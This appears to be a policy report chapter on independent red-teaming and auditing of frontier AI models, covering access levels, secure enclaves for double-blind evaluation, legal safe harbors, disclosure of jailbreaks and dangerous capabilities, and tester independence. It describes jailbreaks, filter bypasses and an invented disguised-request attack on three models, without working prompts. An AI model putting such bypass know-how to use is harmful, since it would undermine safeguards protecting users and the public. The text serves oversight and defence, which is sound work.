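### Documents, staff and time

Even a team with the weights can misunderstand what it sees unless it knows how the developer built the model. Bucknall and colleagues note that GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams, but that this looks less impressive if its training data included some of the many TikZ animals posted online. Without the training data, a tester can't tell whether the model is reasoning or recalling an example. Internal test results also help a team focus on what the company missed, and staff can explain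 which shortcuts they took.

However, documents record only what the company chose to write down. In the weakest form of access, outsiders get just a yes-or-no assurance, as when OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results, which METR could not check from the assurance alone. Companies worry that sharing documents will reveal trade secrets, and that sharing details of training data will expose them to copyright claims. They also fear that an evaluator who works with several developers will carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other. This is a fair point, although a team designed to work with every major developer would have more know-how to pass on than most employees.

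The team also needs time to use what it receives. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In three weeks or less, testers can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat those that went wrong. A team that has a model's weights for five days might well learn less than one that has API access for three months.

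### Secure rooms and research interfaces

The simplest way to share weights safely is to bring the testers to them. Testers can work on a monitored computer in a secure room on the company's premises and leave without a copy. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Brundage and colleagues draw a closer parallel with mergers, where companies let a separate "clean team" read a rival's confidential files but keep its members out of any decision where that knowledge would create a conflict. The investigators who examined OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 also worked on its premises. On-site work is flexible, but it is slow to arrange, and the company can watch everything the testers do.

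Testers can get some of the same benefits remotely through a research API, which lets them run their own analyses on the model's internals without downloading them. In one proposed version, testers write their code using a mock model and mock data supplied by the company, which then runs the code on the real model and data. OpenAI's service for retraining GPT-3.5 was an early and limited example of remote access that went beyond asking the model questions.

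Deciding which results the company can safely return is the difficult part. Sharing a small portion of the weights may be harmless, but the result of a less obvious calculation on them could let someone reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues want a procedure for settling disputes over what to return, and in 2024 they still considered designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure API an open research problem.

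### Hiding the questions as well as the weights

Secure rooms and research APIs protect the model owner's secrets, but evaluators have secrets too. Bucknall and colleagues define a mutual privacy problem as one in which each side needs something the other wants to keep private. For example, the evaluator wants to see the weights, which the owner wants to hide. The owner wants to watch the evaluator in case it breaks the agreed rules, but would then see the test questions, which the evaluator wants to hide.

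There are good reasons to hide those questions. If the questions end up in the training data, the model can do well by remembering them. Questions about hacking or weapons may be dangerous to publish. A company that knows the test can also prepare for it, as Volkswagen did when it programmed cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI developer wouldn't need to build a way to detect the test, because it usually knows when outsiders are testing its model and it controls the model throughout.

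When testers use a company's own API, the company can record every question. Some companies promise certain customers that they will keep no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that outsiders can verify this. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles for measuring reasoning, dealt with the problem by testing OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and keeping their fully private set away from the company.

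Secret tests face two serious objections. Other experts can't criticise a test they can't see, so a badly designed one may stay in use for years. Secrecy also prevents the developer from helping. After an early audit of one of its models by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues would answer the first objection by accrediting testers and keeping secret only what is sensitive. They would answer the second by giving testers more information about the model, even if the testers waste some time rediscovering what the company knows. Losing that time seems acceptable for the sake of independence, but accreditation is a weak substitute for letting other scientists read the test.

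Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets and tell each only what it needs to know. Companies would have to give up some control, and everyone would have to trust the intermediary. A secure enclave is meant to do the same job with hardware. It is a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts data in use, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The hardware also produces a signed fingerprint of the software inside, which both sides can check before sending anything.

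*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how a test in an enclave proceeds with PySyft, a software framework from the non-profit OpenMined:

1. The company prepares the model and the code that runs it, while the evaluator prepares the questions and the code for the test.
2. One of them rents the enclave and pays for it. This party gets one special power, which is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for the signed fingerprint of its software.
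4. Each side uploads its private material, and both review and approve the code before it runs.

The first trial, in 2024, was a rehearsal in which staff from Anthropic and UK AISI used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a secret one, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the whole process took just over 28 minutes, of which the transfer and computation took 71 seconds. The participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

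Two years later, outsiders began testing one of Google's proprietary Gemini models in this way, Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the auditing institute AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran unreleased questions on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights, while Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. This is a big advance on testing GPT-2, though the account comes from the organisation that makes the software. Flash-Lite is also one of Google's smaller models, and the enclaves ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators were relying on the hardware's guarantees rather than on an independent host.

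Both pilots ran prepared questions, which suits an exam better than a red team, because red-teamers change tactics after each answer. They would be much slower if both sides had to approve every new program. Perhaps they could get a single approval for an automated attacker that adapts by itself inside the enclave. Larger models run on many chips at once, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between the chips could leak information about the model.

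Enclaves could also help catch a company that switches versions after a test. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs safety benchmarks on Llama-3.1 inside an enclave and publishes signed results, so users can later check that they are using the model that passed. But Llama's weights are public, so the prototype did not have to protect a company's secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a result without revealing the model, are further from practical use. Bucknall and colleagues note that the auditing proposals built on them assume the company can see the whole test. They also knew of no work on a cryptographic guarantee that a company wasn't recording the questions sent to its API.

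NIST is working with OpenMined to run evaluations that protect both the developer's model and other people's data, and it intends to use the results in voluntary standards.

### Lawsuits and account bans

Researchers who have no agreement with the company can test only the public product, and the terms of service often forbid the most useful tests. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited activities such as jailbreaking without saying clearly when research was exempt. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had reported a "visual plagiarism problem" in its image generator. The evidence comes largely from informal conversations among people who do this work, so it cannot show how many others were too worried to start.

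Two American laws add to the worry. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets companies sue people who get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It is unclear how either law applies to someone who persuades a chatbot to break its rules, and a researcher without a legal department may not want to risk a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues mention that when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI, the company alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

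One proposal is that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would offer an appeal if it suspended one by mistake. In return, researchers would follow coordinated disclosure, usually with a 90-day wait, and stop if they came across other people's data. The company could not be the only judge of good faith.

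Criminals might claim to be researchers to avoid lawsuits and account bans. Courts can manage this in lawsuits by looking at what the person did. Account bans are harder, because a company that sees someone asking for nerve-agent recipes has to decide immediately. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or a public body vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already does something similar for researchers who want Meta's social media data. A company's promise also can't override criminal law. In some places it may be illegal to make an image generator produce certain pictures, even as a test, and only governments can change that.

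Companies have adopted the safe harbor proposal only in part. OpenAI saw an early draft and extended its existing safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though it wasn't entirely clear what those phrases covered. At the time, Anthropic and Meta protected only conventional security research and kept the right to decide who was acting in good faith. In 2025 OpenAI agreed not to ban UK AISI's accounts, which gave one government team the technical half of the proposal. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still urging developers and policymakers to introduce safe harbors, but only for testers who follow established best practices. Even if every company agreed, researchers would be safer using the lowest level of access but would not gain deeper access.

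### Matching the conclusion to the access

Testers with very different access to a model can all report that they found no serious problem. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence such a statement deserves. They designed the levels for audits of whole companies, but a red team's report needs the same kind of label. The dates in the table are estimates they made in January 2026, and those for the last three levels assume substantial investment.

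| Level | Typical duration | Access | What auditors can detect | What they still take on trust | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal information | Dangerous skills that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Most of what the company tells them | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Some model internals, sample training logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | That what they did not sample resembles what they did, and that nobody is actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
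| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

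Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They guess, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. AAL-4 is for cases where nobody can rely on the company's honesty, such as checking whether the United States and China were keeping an agreement on AI safety.

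The column on trust is the most useful for readers. AAL-1 auditors might report that, in three weeks of API access, they found no evidence that a model could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. That is a respectable conclusion, and readers would know from the level that the auditors had little time and mostly took the company's word.

A label still can't replace a list of what the testers saw, because experts define the terms differently. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 access black-box and include in it the model's raw scores for each possible next word. Charnock and colleagues, who have their own scale of three access levels, classify the same scores as grey-box. Casper and colleagues are right that auditors should disclose their access and methods in any case.

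Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 also requires the company to let testers in to interview engineers and find out whether managers ignored warnings. An enclave can hide the weights from testers and the testers' questions from the company, but better technology can't replace this access.

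## What a red team should keep secret and what it should publish

A red team with good access to a model will learn things that someone wants to keep private. Companies can call all of it "security-sensitive", which makes it hard to tell good reasons for secrecy from bad ones. Secrecy may protect everyone else when the information is a working attack on the developer's safeguards, but for training methods it protects the developer's investment. The team and the company should agree on rules for each kind of information before testing starts, because after a bad result each side will know which rules suit it.

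### Five kinds of sensitive information

| Kind | Example | Who decides on release | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Model architecture, training data and methods | The developer | Leave them out of the report |
| Security details | An unrepaired hole in the company's monitoring | The developer, until an agreed deadline | Publish after repair |
| Information hazards | A working jailbreak, or a model's usable answer about a pathogen | Nobody has clear authority | Give details only to people who can reduce the danger |
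| Classified threat intelligence | Evidence that a foreign group is using a flaw | The agency that classified it | Cleared readers, and a sanitised version for others |
| Personal and customer data | Chat logs that testers come across | The users and customers | Delete or anonymise |

Trade secrets are the easiest to deal with, because readers rarely need them to understand a danger. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a US system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities that would leave architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning methods out of the reports. Companies would then have less to fear from a leak, and thieves would have less reason to target the office that stores the reports. The reports would still state how much computing power the developer used, on which chips and where, which some developers would probably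 also consider a trade secret.

Information hazards are harder to handle than trade secrets because a developer can waive its own trade secrets but can't consent on behalf of the people an attacker might poison. Neither the developer's permission nor its objection should decide whether the red team publishes hazardous findings.

A model may work out classified information that nobody leaked to it. According to O'Brien and colleagues, someone who prompted a model for nuclear secrets could face criminal penalties under the Atomic Energy Act and the Espionage Act, although the legal questions may be new. Checking a result can also be a crime, for example if a tester has to make an illegal drug to find out whether the model's design works.

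One finding often contains several kinds of information. Suppose testers find a log where a customer gets past a filter and asks about a pathogen. The customer's name is personal data, the model's answer is an information hazard, and the weakness in the filter is a security detail. The team can delete the name, keep the answer secret, and publish the weakness once the filter is fixed. Keeping the whole log secret would be simpler, but readers would never learn that the filter had failed.

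Embarrassment to a company does not belong in the table as a reason for secrecy. O'Brien and colleagues want the office that receives reports to make sure that companies don't risk reputational damage by sending them, which may be reasonable if it gets companies to report voluntarily. It would be a bad rule for a red team, because people want a red team largely so that they can learn about results a company would prefer not to publish.

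### Who can use a warning

The developer needs the most detail, including the exact prompts, because its engineers have to reproduce the flaw. They can then retrain the model, add a filter, restrict who uses the model or withdraw it. Other developers need the method to test their own models, but they don't need the first company's internal documents. Deployers, the businesses that build products on someone else's model, usually can't repair it, but they can turn off a feature, stop an agent from reaching sensitive files or switch to another model. To do that, they need to know which versions are affected and what the signs of an attack are, but they don't need to know how to carry one out.

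Agencies can do things that no company can, such as patching weak points in government systems, warning allied governments and tightening export controls. Some of the most useful recipients of a red team's findings do not build models. Companies that make DNA to order generally screen orders for similarities to known pathogens. If an AI tool could design a dangerous protein that resembled nothing on their lists, those companies would need to know at once.

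People can stop using a flawed product, and voters and journalists can press for changes. They need to know how serious the flaw was, how long the company took to deal with it and whether an outsider checked the repair. A red team can publish all of this without including a prompt that an attacker could copy.

### When secrecy helps and when it hides failure

Lee (2024), in *No Safety Without Standards*, warns that a detailed account of how someone jailbroke a model can become a blueprint for attackers, and notes that companies have limited the release of red-team data for this reason. But other developers may well have the same flaw, since Casper and colleagues describe attacks that researchers built on open models and then used on closed ones. A developer that tells nobody leaves its rivals' customers exposed, and can hide an unflattering result while claiming to protect the public.

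Secrecy is most useful when the company can fix the flaw. The team can publish once the fix has removed the danger, so secrecy only delays publication. Many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix, so the delay could last indefinitely. Secrecy then helps only if somebody uses the time to reduce the danger in another way, such as restricting access to the model or protecting likely targets. Restricting access is impossible once people have downloaded the model.

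What a red team should publish also depends on what attackers already know. Publishing a trick that criminals trade every day does defenders little harm, though it may spread the trick from a few experts to many amateurs. O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders have time as long as malicious people either don't know that a capability exists or can't get hold of a model that has it. A developer can therefore say more about a dangerous skill in an unreleased model than about the same skill in a public one, as long as it keeps the weights secure and no other company has trained a similar model.

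Attackers may also find the flaw themselves during the wait. Suppose, for illustration, that a malicious group has a 1% chance each day of discovering it. Over a seven-day wait, the chance of discovery is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7%. Over 90 days it is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. If the daily chance is only 0.1%, the 90-day figure falls to about 9%. Nobody knows the true rates for AI models, but these figures suggest that a team should wait less time when the attack was easy to find. Red teams that record their hours already have some evidence of how easy an attack was to find.

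The reasons for keeping an attack secret seldom apply to its result. When readers learned that UK AISI had needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, attackers gained no prompt to copy. The exceptions are mostly in biology, where stating that a particular kind of tool can produce a particular kind of pathogen would show people where to look. A company that claims such an exception should have to persuade an outsider who has read the full result.

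### Deadlines and standard reports

The usual compromise in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw reports it privately to the owner and publishes it after a deadline, typically 90 days. The deadline prevents the owner from relying on the finder's silence to avoid fixing the flaw. Ideally, the finder tests the fix before publishing. If several owners' systems have the same flaw, the finder or a coordinator has to tell all of them and try to get them to finish their fixes at about the same time.

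Federal News Network's *Gold Eagle won't stop breaches on its own* (2026) cites a Verizon estimate that the median time from disclosure to patch for ordinary software is 43 days and rising. AI developers can be quicker when they run the model on their own machines, because they can change it for every customer at once. OpenAI took one business day to fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Ninety days would have been far more than it needed, but may be too short for a weakness that requires retraining.

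The deadline can still force a decision when a flaw can't be completely repaired. By the agreed date, the developer would have to state whether it has repaired the flaw, reduced the danger in some other way or decided to accept the risk. The red team would then publish that decision, with the amount of technical detail depending on who could still misuse it. A patch would be better, but this prevents an unfixable flaw from being kept secret indefinitely.

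*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposes standard flaw reports that are easier to submit, reproduce and sort, along with rules of engagement for researchers. It also calls for developers to run broad disclosure programmes with legal safe harbors, and for shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone the flaw might affect. A red team could adopt the standard form without anyone's permission, but distributing the reports requires recipients who have agreed to read them.

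Officials who use the same form can still disagree about how urgent a flaw is. O'Brien and colleagues point out that one official might use "high" for a danger that could be expected to kill ten people, while another might reserve it for a thousand. They prefer a system from computer security that sorts flaws by the response they require, such as "track", "attend" or "act", to one that scores technical severity from 1 to 10. This seems sensible for AI, because a technically trivial jailbreak can expose a very dangerous skill.

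### Redactions, tiers and cleared staff

Companies will ask outside teams to remove passages from reports, sometimes with good reason. Readers can't tell why a paragraph was blacked out, so the team should label each redaction with the kind of information removed, who asked for the removal and whether the team agreed. The team should also state whether the missing material would change the conclusion. Testers whose contracts let the company redact anything non-public, as OpenAI's terms did in the Hugging Face investigation, can still ask for the right to publish these labels.

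A red team can redact less if it releases its report in tiers. The developer receives everything, other developers and agencies receive a technical version without trade secrets or personal data, and the public receives the findings and the reasons for them. Banking supervisors similarly read unpublished reports of staged attacks on banks. Security teams also use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that tell each recipient how widely they may share something. The labels rely on recipients to follow them, so they suit a warning about a jailbreak better than a working method for making a pathogen.

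Tiered reporting is risky because the public version may become more reassuring than the private one. METR noticed this in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report because it had also seen non-public material. A team that writes several versions should therefore have someone who has read them all confirm publicly that they support the same conclusions.

Only staff with security clearances can see classified evidence, and there will never be many of them. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, expects that clearing people in private companies will remain slow and that only US citizens will qualify, which would exclude many AI researchers. She suggests a small cleared core, supplemented by people whom an agency briefs once on a particular matter. The core would have to pass warnings to everyone else through "tear lines", less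 classified versions of intelligence products that agencies prepare for sharing. Clearances also create problems for an independent team, because an agency can withdraw them and cleared members can't fully explain their reasons to colleagues or the public.

### Reporting a dangerous skill

A jailbreak is a fault, but some of the most worrying findings concern models that work exactly as intended. If a model is excellent at finding holes in software, its developer can't simply repair the skill away, and the people who own the software are the ones who need to act. O'Brien and colleagues call such skills dual-use capabilities because people can use them for defence as well as attack. They interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society while designing their reporting system, which has three roles:

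1. A finder, such as a developer, an outside red team or a government tester, discovers the capability and reports it.
2. A coordinator, preferably a government office, checks what kind of danger it is and decides who should know.
3. Defenders verify the report and take countermeasures. These include agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and firms that make DNA.

Biological reports would go to a group led by the health department, nuclear ones to the body responsible for nuclear weapons, and cyber ones to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI). No existing agency is clearly responsible for the risk of AI systems acting on their own, so the coordinator would keep those reports. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That is cheap, but it excludes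 what the defenders would spend acting on the reports.

In one hypothetical scenario, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit security flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. CISA confirms this, the developer tightens its own security, and agencies use the model to find flaws and patch them. When an adversary of the United States builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

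Hersman recounts that in 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release and gave defenders controlled access through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 12 June the US government nonetheless forced Anthropic to take down Mythos and Fable 5, a version with safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision and said the jailbreak that prompted it was narrow. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman blames the lack of standard processes and shared facts, and compares the episode to a pickup game in which the players make up the rules as they go.

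A reporting office would have given both sides a common record, but companies might still hesitate to report to it because they fear leaks, lawsuits and regulators. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed also thought that official definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, which could lead companies to report everything out of caution or nothing out of nervousness. A government agency that learns of a powerful new way to attack computers may also want to keep it for its own use. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the United States could signal to other countries that it won't turn a reported capability into a weapon, but those countries would have little means of checking.

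They wanted Congress to make reporting mandatory, partly because the 2023 executive order then in force was a weak legal basis for it. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. According to Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, his June 2026 order, number 14409, prohibits mandatory AI licensing and directs agencies to negotiate voluntary access to models before release. For now, a federal reporting system would probably have to rely on developers agreeing to take part.

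### Companies warning each other

The main arrangement between companies for sharing safety information is a voluntary agreement that all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that the agreement covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety purposes, including red teaming.

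The restrictions exist partly because of competition law. Companies that exchange information about their products can look like a cartel, and a warning about an AI model may reveal how far ahead the model is. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission assured companies that sharing cyber threat information would not normally raise competition problems. O'Brien and colleagues caution that this assurance may not extend to AI, since information about a new capability may be inherently commercially sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum's members worked with their lawyers for about a year to define the scope of their agreement, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. As another protection, Hersman suggests having companies send anonymised data to a separate body that combines it, so that rivals don't exchange it directly.

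It is hard to judge how well the Forum's arrangement works, because the industry is reporting on itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and the Forum claims that this led to concrete improvements. Developers outside the Forum, including xAI and the Chinese companies, don't receive this information, and neither do independent red teams. The Forum plans to bring in more AI companies and is exploring ways to share with governments. An outside team could press for the right to submit findings and to learn which members had acted on them.

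The Forum also argues that governments should not let voluntary sharing trigger a legal duty to report. Companies would otherwise share less, particularly the near misses and odd signals that may warn of trouble early. This is reasonable for near misses, but a company shouldn't be able to avoid reporting a serious incident by telling its competitors first. Lawmakers can prevent this by requiring companies to report serious incidents whether or not they have already shared them elsewhere.

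### Centres for sharing threats

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, where companies pool warnings about cyberattacks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one devoted to AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan assigned it to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber office. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a senior CISA official described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and gave no completion date.

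AI may not need a new centre. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, argues for using existing ones in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, though it has an interest in the answer. CISA (2025) also published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the government. O'Brien and colleagues worry that a centre for every sort of AI risk would receive too many reports and react too slowly to the few that mattered. Existing centres can probably handle an attack on a company's AI software, but they are much less suited to handling a finding that a model can help someone make a virus.

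The White House has since launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, but it handles flaws that AI systems find in ordinary software rather than flaws in AI systems, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes software that screens incoming reports, removes duplicates and feeds valid ones into CISA's existing disclosure programme. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. When Gold Eagle launched in July 2026, the administration had not specified how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).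 Any centre for AI flaws would need to solve the same problem, since attackers would want to steal a central list of unrepaired weaknesses.

None of these bodies can give companies routine access to classified intelligence. Hersman's proposed AI Threat Fusion Center would fill that gap, starting with biological threats. Companies would supply suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and outputs, and findings about what their models can do, but not identifiable user logs or proprietary information. Agencies would supply intelligence about how hostile groups try to use AI, so that developers could design safeguards against real threats. Companies and agencies would govern the centre together, and its cleared staff would also test frontier models using classified knowledge. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes a lighter alternative, with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as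 the hub and CAISI contributing what it learns from industry and outside evaluators.

Hersman wants firm barriers to keep regulators and the police from using shared threat data to punish a company. Few companies would take part without them, particularly after the government's treatment of Mythos. But the barriers should protect only the report itself. A regulator that finds the same negligence through its own inspection should still be able to punish the company, even if the company told the centre first. The public would have to take the centre's classified tests on trust, so the centre could complement an independent red team but couldn't replace one.

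Legal protection for sharing information is uncertain even in ordinary computer security. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability when they share signs of cyberattacks and ways to defend against them. Its protections were due to expire in September 2025, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that Congress has extended them only to 11 December 2026. Thirty-five business associations want lawmakers to keep a House provision that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

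Even a renewed Act would leave gaps. A jailbreak that makes a model discuss virology is probably not what the law means by a sign of a cyberattack. Hersman adds that a company may break export-control law by passing on findings that could help someone build a weapon, so it is safer for the company to say nothing. Congress would have to address the export-control problem separately.

### An invented case: one flaw in three models

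In this invented example, an independent red team finds a way to disguise requests so that models from three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, help plan attacks on industrial control systems. Alder and Birch run their models on their own machines, while Cedar lets anyone download its model. The team doesn't know that an intelligence agency has classified evidence of a hostile group using the same method. The example also includes a government coordinator and two team members with security clearances.

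| | Day 0 | Day 7 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, Birch and Cedar | The full method, results for their own model, and an unclassified warning from the agency | Results of the team's tests on their repairs | The final report, after a chance to request redactions |
| The agency | The full method and all results | What each company has and hasn't repaired | The final report |
| Other developers | Nothing | The method, for testing their own models only | The technical report |
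| Deployers | Nothing | Affected versions, signs of attack and protective steps | Which repairs worked |
| The public | Nothing | The names of the models, what users should do and the date of the full report | The findings and timeline, without working prompts |

On day 0 the team contacts each company separately, so the three rivals don't have to discuss their products with each other. It also informs the coordinator, who passes the report to the agency. The agency recognises the trick but can't reveal how it learned of the hostile group. It briefs the team's two cleared members and sends everyone else a tear-line version, which contains only a warning to assume attackers know the method. The team had planned to tell nobody else for 90 days, but silence no longer keeps the trick from the people most likely to use it, so the team moves the first public warning to day 7.

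By then Alder has added a filter that withstands a day of attacks. Birch's filter fails after two hours, so Birch restricts the affected feature to customers whose identity it has checked. Cedar releases a safer version but can't recall the old one. Deployers who use Cedar's model need the warning most, because they have to replace their own copies. The agency asks the team not to mention that anyone is exploiting the flaw, because the hostile group might realise that someone is watching. The team agrees but refuses to delay the warning, since it found the flaw without the agency's help and the users are in danger now.

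On day 90 the team publishes how long the attack took to find, which models it worked on and how each company responded. Alder and Birch have made lasting repairs by then, so publishing the prompts would do their customers little harm. But many people are still running Cedar's old version, so the team gives the prompts only to researchers the coordinator has vetted. The agency's evidence stays classified.

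Birch asks the team to remove the paragraph about its first filter, saying that it reveals a security detail. The team keeps the paragraph because the filter is no longer in use and the paragraph doesn't explain how to get past its replacement.

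## Who pays and staffs the team, and whether it can stay independent

A company may not invite back a team that refuses to delete an embarrassing paragraph. This puts pressure on the team even if nobody offers a bribe, because it has salaries to pay and only a handful of companies have the models it wants to test. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor in this position has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

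### How testers come to depend on developers

Fees are the most obvious way a tester depends on the developer it tests. Even if the contract says the fee doesn't depend on the result, the developer can still choose not to hire the tester again next year. Many assessors are small, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out, so they can easily come to rely on regular work from one AI company. A tester that gets half its income from one developer would probably have to lay people off if that developer went elsewhere.

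Testers who refuse fees from AI companies still depend on them for access to models. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, argues that METR has dealt with the problem of fees but can test unreleased models only for as long as the companies allow it. That dependence is why METR avoided comparing the companies in its Frontier Risk Report. Companies can also limit the time testers get. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

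Free computing is easier to overlook than a fee because no money changes hands. The outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face took no fee but relied on free access to OpenAI's models. METR has disclosed that it has a reason to keep relations with companies "cordial" because it uses their products for free and works on non-public models.

Donors and future employers can influence a tester without saying anything. If a foundation's founder owns shares in a developer, the testers it funds can look that up and may hesitate to criticize the developer. A researcher who hopes to work at a developer next year may also soften this year's report, knowing that the developer will read it.

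### When it pays to soften a report

A simple inequality shows what these pressures have in common. A tester gains by softening a report when

B > q × C

where B is the value of the future business that a softer report would keep, q is the chance that someone exposes the softening, and C is what exposure would cost the tester. "Business" here includes access, free computing, donations and jobs as well as fees.

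Suppose, for illustration, that a tester would lose $1 million in future work by writing a harsh report, and $5 million in contracts and reputation if it were caught softening the report. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected cost of softening is $500,000, so the tester gains financially by softening. It would no longer gain if the chance of being caught rose above 20%, or if that chance stayed at 10% and the future work at stake fell below $500,000.

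In AI testing, the chance of exposure is probably low. A tester rarely needs to lie, since it can choose a milder word or leave out a finding that isn't quite certain, and few outsiders see enough of the evidence to notice. But a small non-profit may have little to sell except its reputation, so exposure would do it great harm. The inequality describes a temptation, but it doesn't prove that anyone gives in to it. METR, for example, has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports.

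Each of the usual remedies works on one of the three terms.

| Remedy | Term it changes | Why it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company chooses the tester | Lowers B | A harsh report no longer costs the tester its next job | Needs several competent testers |
| A right of access for several years | Lowers B | The company can't shut the tester out after a bad report | The company can still be slow and unhelpful |
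| Many funders, none of them large | Lowers B | The tester can survive losing any one of them | The funders may share the same views or investments |
| A waiting period before staff join a developer | Lowers B | A job offer is further away and less certain | Puts off good recruits |
| A second team that repeats some of the tests | Raises q | Softened results no longer match | More people see the company's secrets |
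| Published terms, evidence and conflicts of interest | Raises q | Readers know where to look | Redactions can hide the important parts |
| An accreditation that testers can lose | Raises C | Exposure ends the tester's business | Somebody has to police it |

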